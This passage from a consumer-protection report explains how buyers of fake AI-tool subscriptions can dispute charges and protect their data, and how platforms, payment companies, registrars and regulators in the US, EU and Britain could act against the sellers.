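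In a chargeback, the buyer's bank reverses a card payment after the buyer disputes it. The buyer explains the problem to the bank, which sends a claim through the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the bank that handles the seller's payments. That bank takes the money back from the seller, who can accept the loss or contest it with evidence. If the two banks still disagree, the card network can decide. Any refund the buyer receives before then may be provisional.

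The buyer needs to choose the ground that matches what happened.

| What happened | Ground for the dispute | Useful evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The buyer paid and got no working tool | Service not provided | Screenshots of the failure, and messages to the seller |
| The tool worked but was not what the page described | Service not as described | A saved copy of the sales page, and examples of the results |
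| The seller kept charging after the buyer cancelled | Cancelled recurring payment | The dated cancellation message |
| The seller took a payment that the buyer never approved | Unauthorised payment | The card statement, and the receipt for any payment the buyer did approve |

Money is hardest to recover when an imitation site delivered the real model. The buyer was wrong about who the seller was but received roughly the product described on the page. The closest ground for disputing the charge is then "not as described", and a bank might reject it.

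Someone who chose the $89 plan and entered a card number authorised that payment, even if the site misled them. A claim that the payment was unauthorised would be false, and it would probably fail because the seller could produce a record of the Google login, which is good evidence that the account's owner was there.

Which?, a British consumer group, describes a shopper whose bank and PayPal treated recurring payments to an unfamiliar company as authorised because the shopper had passed two-factor checks. The shopper got a full refund only after Which? intervened.

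Visa and Mastercard generally allow 120 days for these disputes. The period can start on the date the service was due if the seller never provides it, or on the date the service stopped if it ends partway through. Someone who pays $2,000 for a year and finds the site gone in the eighth month could therefore still have time to file a dispute. Visa's outer limit is 540 days from the payment.

US credit card holders also have a legal right to dispute a billing error, including a charge for a service the seller did not deliver as agreed. They must write to the card issuer within 60 days after it sent the first statement showing the charge. The issuer then has two billing cycles, up to a maximum of 90 days, to resolve the dispute. Debit card holders lack this right for undelivered services and depend mainly on the card network's rules.

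British credit card holders have a stronger right under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act, which makes the card issuer share the seller's liability for misrepresentation or breach of contract when the item's price is over £100 and no more than £30,000. The buyer can claim from the card issuer even if the seller has disappeared. A $2,000 annual plan costs enough to qualify, but one month on the $89 plan doesn't. The right may not apply if the buyer paid through an intermediary, because that can break the legal link between the card issuer and the seller.

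Americans filed 158 million of these disputes with their banks in 2025, up 29% since 2021, according to *Bloomberg calls chargebacks "friendly fraud"* (Toohey, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg Businessweek article. "Friendly fraud" is when a customer disputes a charge they know is valid. A bank that sees a lot of it has reason to be wary of a customer who admits choosing the plan, so specific evidence is more useful than a general complaint that the site was a scam.

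Recorded Future found subscription schemes in which the sales site hid the recurring charge while a separate website, registered with the payment company, displayed it clearly. In a dispute, the seller could point the bank to the second website, and the buyer's screenshot might be the only evidence of what the sales site showed.

Some disputes do go smoothly. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, describes a woman who made a "one-time" $5 payment to the advice site JustAnswer and then discovered she had been signed up for a $65 subscription. Her credit card company later removed the charge.

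### Withdrawing the site's Google access

Buyers can remove the site from the list of applications connected to their Google account, which ends its permission to fetch their details from Google. Removing it doesn't cancel the subscription or stop card payments, because the seller charges the card through a payment company that has no connection to the Google login. It also doesn't delete the buyer's account on the site or the name and email address the seller already has.

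It is sensible to cancel the subscription before removing the site's access to the Google account, since the Google button may be the only way into the site's billing page. A buyer who has already removed access can usually get back in by signing in with Google and consenting again.

A buyer who typed a password only on Google's real page does not need to change it, because the fake site never received it. But if the buyer also created a password on the fake site and uses the same one for other accounts, those accounts need a new password.

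### Uploaded files

A buyer can ask the seller to delete uploaded files. Data protection law in the European Union and Britain gives people the right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances, and the seller normally has one month to respond. The law also covers sellers based elsewhere who offer services to people there. In the US, rights vary by state, and California's law exempts many small businesses.

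As with refunds, the difficulty is that the buyer may have only an email address to write to. The account's delete button may also hide a file while leaving a copy on the server.

The safer assumption is that the seller still has the files, so the buyer can try to limit what anyone could do with them. If a document contained a password or account number, the buyer can change the password or warn the bank. If the document belonged to an employer or client, they need to know. Someone who uploaded a voice recording could turn off voice recognition at any bank that uses it to identify callers, because a voice is harder to change than a password.

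### Reporting the site

US buyers can report a site to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, and to the FBI's complaint centre. Buyers in England, Wales and Northern Ireland can use a national service called Report Fraud, and those in Scotland can report to the police. EU buyers can report to their national police or consumer authority.

These agencies seldom recover an individual's $89, but they are useful because they collect reports. A single complaint about a disappointing AI tool looks like an ordinary consumer dispute, but 50 complaints that name the same merchant account would be evidence of a common seller.

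Buyers should also report the site to the companies whose services it used, such as Google, which accepts reports about deceptive pages and connected applications, and to the maker of the copied product, which may not know that the imitation exists. Anyone who then contacts a buyer offering to recover the money for a fee is probably running another scam.

### What could Google do?

If an application called "GPT-6 Astra" broke Google's rule against confusing names, Google could suspend it, and the sign-in button would stop working. Google can also warn people about deceptive pages through Safe Browsing, which is built into Chrome and several other browsers.

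Blocking the sign-in would stop new visitors from reaching the price list. But an operator could register another application, or replace the Google button with an email form. Google has less reason to act against an unfamiliar brand, whose application may comply with all of Google's rules.

Blocking the sign-in could also stop customers who had logged in only through Google from reaching the page where they cancel, while the seller's payment company could continue to charge their cards. The block would therefore work better if the payment company closed the seller's account at the same time.

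### Payment companies

Closing the seller's merchant account, which lets a business accept card payments, does more direct damage than blocking a login because it stops both new sales and renewals. The operator can set up another website for very little money, but Recorded Future describes merchant accounts as expensive for scammers to acquire.

Card networks can make it harder for an operator to get a new merchant account after losing one. Mastercard lists merchants whose accounts payment companies have closed for reasons such as fraud or excessive chargebacks, and other payment companies check the list before accepting a new customer. Entries stay on it for five years. The list is less useful if the operator applies with someone else's identity.

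Buyers approve the payments themselves, so the transactions look normal to banks and payment companies until somebody complains. Recorded Future found that scammers plan for this delay by keeping spare domains ready and frequently moving their merchant accounts between sites.

Scammers also hide the link between the payment account and the site. A scammer can apply for an account with a harmless website, which passes the payment company's checks, and then use the account to charge customers of a different site. Investigators call this transaction laundering. It is unknown whether the subscription network did it.

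Small sellers can also stay below the thresholds of automatic monitoring. Visa's main programme generally flags an online merchant only when fraud reports and disputes exceed a set share of its payments and there are at least 1,500 of them in a month. At $89 each, 1,500 disputed payments would total $133,500. A network that spread a few hundred unhappy customers over several merchant accounts would probably not reach that number, though a payment company can close an account over far fewer complaints.

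US regulators say some payment companies have helped the schemes they were supposed to screen out. The FTC alleged that Paddle, a payment company, opened merchant accounts for deceptive tech-support sellers, some of whom had posed as Microsoft or McAfee, and helped them avoid scrutiny by banks and card networks. Paddle agreed in 2025 to pay $5 million to settle the case. The complaint concerned sellers other than the fake AI sites. Regulators pursue payment companies because they have a known address and money to pay a settlement, even when the sellers do not.

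### Hosts and domain registrars

A hosting company stores a website's files and can remove a site that breaks its terms. The site's operator can then upload the same files to another host, perhaps within a day, and keep the web address. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires hosts to give people a way to report illegal content and to decide on the reports carefully, but it doesn't require them to search for such content.

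The registrar that sold a domain can suspend it, which is harder to work around because links, search results and Google's sign-in settings all depend on the domain. Since April 2024, the contracts of registrars that sell .com and other generic domains have required them to act on well-supported reports of phishing, malware and a few other technical abuses. Those contracts don't cover ordinary disputes about what a website sells.

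Someone reporting an imitation site as phishing would need to point to the payment step, because a registrar that looked only at the login would find a genuine Google page. A report about a site selling under an unfamiliar brand would have little chance of success unless a buyer could show that the product did not exist, and even then the registrar might consider it a matter for a court. Country-code domains such as .ai have separate rules.

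### Owners of the copied names

Companies whose names appear on the imitation sites can complain to all of these firms, and a complaint from OpenAI is likely to get more attention than one from a customer. They can also sue for trademark infringement or use a cheaper procedure, the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy, which applies to .com and many other domains. The owner has to prove all of the following:

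- The domain is identical or confusingly similar to a trademark in which the owner has rights.
- The person who registered the domain has no right or legitimate interest in it.
- That person registered the domain, and is using it, in bad faith.

If the panel agrees with the trademark owner, it can cancel the domain or transfer it to the owner, but it can't award money to the owner or to deceived buyers. The procedure can go ahead even if the registrant uses a false name or never replies, so it is one of the few legal remedies that work well against an unidentified seller.

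The procedure's weakness is its cost. The World Intellectual Property Organization, which handles many of these cases, charges $1,500 for a single panellist to decide a complaint about one to five domains, and a case usually takes about two months. The same money would pay for more than 100 new sites at $14 each. A trademark owner can include several domains in one complaint if the same person controls them, so better evidence that one person runs the sites would make the procedure cheaper.

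The domain also has to contain the trademark or something close to it. The procedure would not cover a site that copied a name only on the page, though ordinary trademark law could still apply. OpenAI might have to defend its rights in the letters "GPT", since the US trademark office refused to register them in February 2024 because they merely describe a type of software. That refusal did not settle OpenAI's rights elsewhere, or in "GPT-6 Astra" as a whole.

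The maker of DaVinci Resolve has sold software under that name for years, so it could make a straightforward complaint. Omegle has closed, so its former owner may have little reason to spend money protecting the name. An unfamiliar brand has no other owner, unless it resembles an existing trademark.

### The kit's seller

The kit's seller could end the operator's licence, if the terms allow it, and refuse further updates. The sites would probably keep working, because customers who buy website code normally run it on a server separate from the seller's. The seller could help more by giving investigators the purchase records. It has no obvious duty to monitor how customers use a lawful product, and it would be hard to justify treating all its customers more strictly on the evidence of one network.

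### US law

The FTC's impersonation rule, in force since April 2024, bars sellers from posing as another business or misrepresenting a connection with one, even by implication. A site that sold "GPT-6 Astra" without naming OpenAI could still break the rule if visitors would reasonably think they were dealing with OpenAI. The FTC can ask a court for refunds and for civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

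The rule does little against sites with invented names, because they impersonate no real business. A false customer list might still break it if the list implied that those companies endorsed the product. A separate FTC rule, in force since October 2024, bans fake reviews and testimonials. It could apply to operators who left the kit's sample testimonials on a page for an unrelated tool, if they knew or should have known the testimonials were false. The FTC Act also prohibits deceptive and unfair practices, whatever brand name a seller uses.

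On 24 September 2026, three days after the Malwarebytes report but apparently by coincidence, the FTC (2026) asked for public comment on whether to update the impersonation rule to address the role of platforms. In its notice, the FTC argued that search engines, social media and other platforms "profit from optimizing online ads for third parties", whether or not those parties are legitimate, according to MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026). A new duty for advertising platforms would affect sites like these only if they attract visitors through ads, and it is unclear how people found this network.

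The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA) covers online subscriptions that continue until the customer cancels. According to the FTC's *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026), the Act requires sellers to clearly disclose all material terms before taking billing details, get the customer's express informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the recurring charges.

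An imitation site with a working cancel button could arguably meet the last of these requirements and still fail the first, because the FTC has read "material terms" broadly. In a 2021 case against MoviePass, a cinema subscription service, the FTC argued that ROSCA covered false statements about the service itself as well as the billing. On that reading, a seller who hides that the plan doesn't come from OpenAI has left out a material term. An unfamiliar brand that states its price, renews as promised and lets people cancel may comply with ROSCA even if its owner is hard to identify. Buyers can't sue under the Act themselves, so they depend on the FTC or a state attorney general.

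The "click to cancel" rule would have gone further. The FTC adopted it in October 2024 to make leaving a subscription as easy as joining. A federal appeals court struck it down on 8 July 2025 because the FTC had skipped a required preliminary analysis of the rule's economic effects, but ROSCA remained in force.

The part of the FTC's own rule that is still in force dates from 1973. It covers only plans, such as book clubs, in which a company announces goods and sends them unless the customer declines. FTC staff estimated in 2024 that 25 sellers were subject to it. On 13 March 2026 the FTC began again to revise the rule, asking for comments on possible changes by 13 April. It must publish a specific proposal and consult on it before it can adopt a new rule, and no replacement is known to have taken effect.

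Some states, including California, Colorado, Vermont and Virginia, have their own subscription laws. New York City adopted click-to-cancel rules in July 2026, according to Bode's *click to cancel*. Easier cancellation would help subscribers leave the network's sites, but it would not reveal who had been taking their money.

### EU and British law

European law deals more directly with anonymous sellers. Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, an online trader must give its identity, postal address, telephone number and email address before a contract binds the consumer. The E-Commerce Directive also requires online businesses to keep their name, address and contact details easily accessible. Britain has kept similar rules since leaving the EU.

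In the United States, a missing company name on an unfamiliar brand's site is mainly a reason for suspicion, but a site that sells to consumers in France or Britain without one is breaking the law, even if its product works. Honest beginners also break this law, so a violation doesn't prove fraud, but a regulator can act on it without first showing that the AI tool was fake.

EU and British law also prohibit imitation sites from promoting a product in a way that deliberately misleads consumers into thinking a particular manufacturer made it. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can now decide such cases without going to court, and can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

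Consumers in the EU and Britain normally have 14 days to cancel an online contract without giving a reason. If they asked for a service to start immediately, they may have to pay for the days they used. For digital content, such as a downloaded video, they can lose the right to cancel if they agreed to immediate delivery and acknowledged that they would lose it. A continuing AI subscription is more likely to count as a service than as digital content.

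If the trader never told the buyer about the right to cancel, the cancellation period can extend by up to 12 months, and the buyer doesn't have to pay for the service used in the meantime. A site with no company name may well have left out the cancellation notice too. A buyer who discovers the problem after three months could still have a right to a full refund, but would need to find someone to pay it.

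Since 19 June 2026, EU rules have also required traders to provide an online withdrawal function if consumers can make a contract through their website. Britain has passed rules that require reminders before subscriptions renew and make it easier to cancel. The government postponed them until at least autumn 2026, so they almost certainly wouldn't cover a plan bought in early September.

### Enforcing the law against an unknown seller

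To use most of these rights, a buyer must know whom to sue. Small claims courts need a defendant's name and an address for the court papers. Even a stated address may not help. The online shop in the Which? case named a skincare brand as its operator on one page and a Hong Kong firm on another. It claimed to ship its goods from Britain but sent them from Wuhan.

The FTC's recent subscription cases have mostly involved companies it could easily identify, including Amazon, Adobe and Uber. In July 2026 it filed a complaint against a network of apps, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Widens Subscription Crackdown With Sweeping Complaint Against Genesis Tech* (2026). That network resembles the fake subscription sites more closely, but the FTC knew which company to accuse.

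Regulators can act against operators they haven't identified. In 2020 the FTC sued the unknown operators of 25 websites that pretended to sell Clorox and Lysol cleaning products, and a court ordered them to stop. EU consumer authorities can order a host to remove a site or a registrar to delete its domain when nothing else would stop serious harm to consumers. British courts can make similar orders.

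Such a case would be easiest to bring against the imitation sites, because the regulator can see the copied name without testing the product. For the unfamiliar brands, a European authority could start with the missing company details, while the FTC would probably need buyer complaints or a test purchase. An order taking the sites offline protects future customers, but to refund existing ones, the authorities would also have to find the merchant accounts and freeze the money before the operator moved it.
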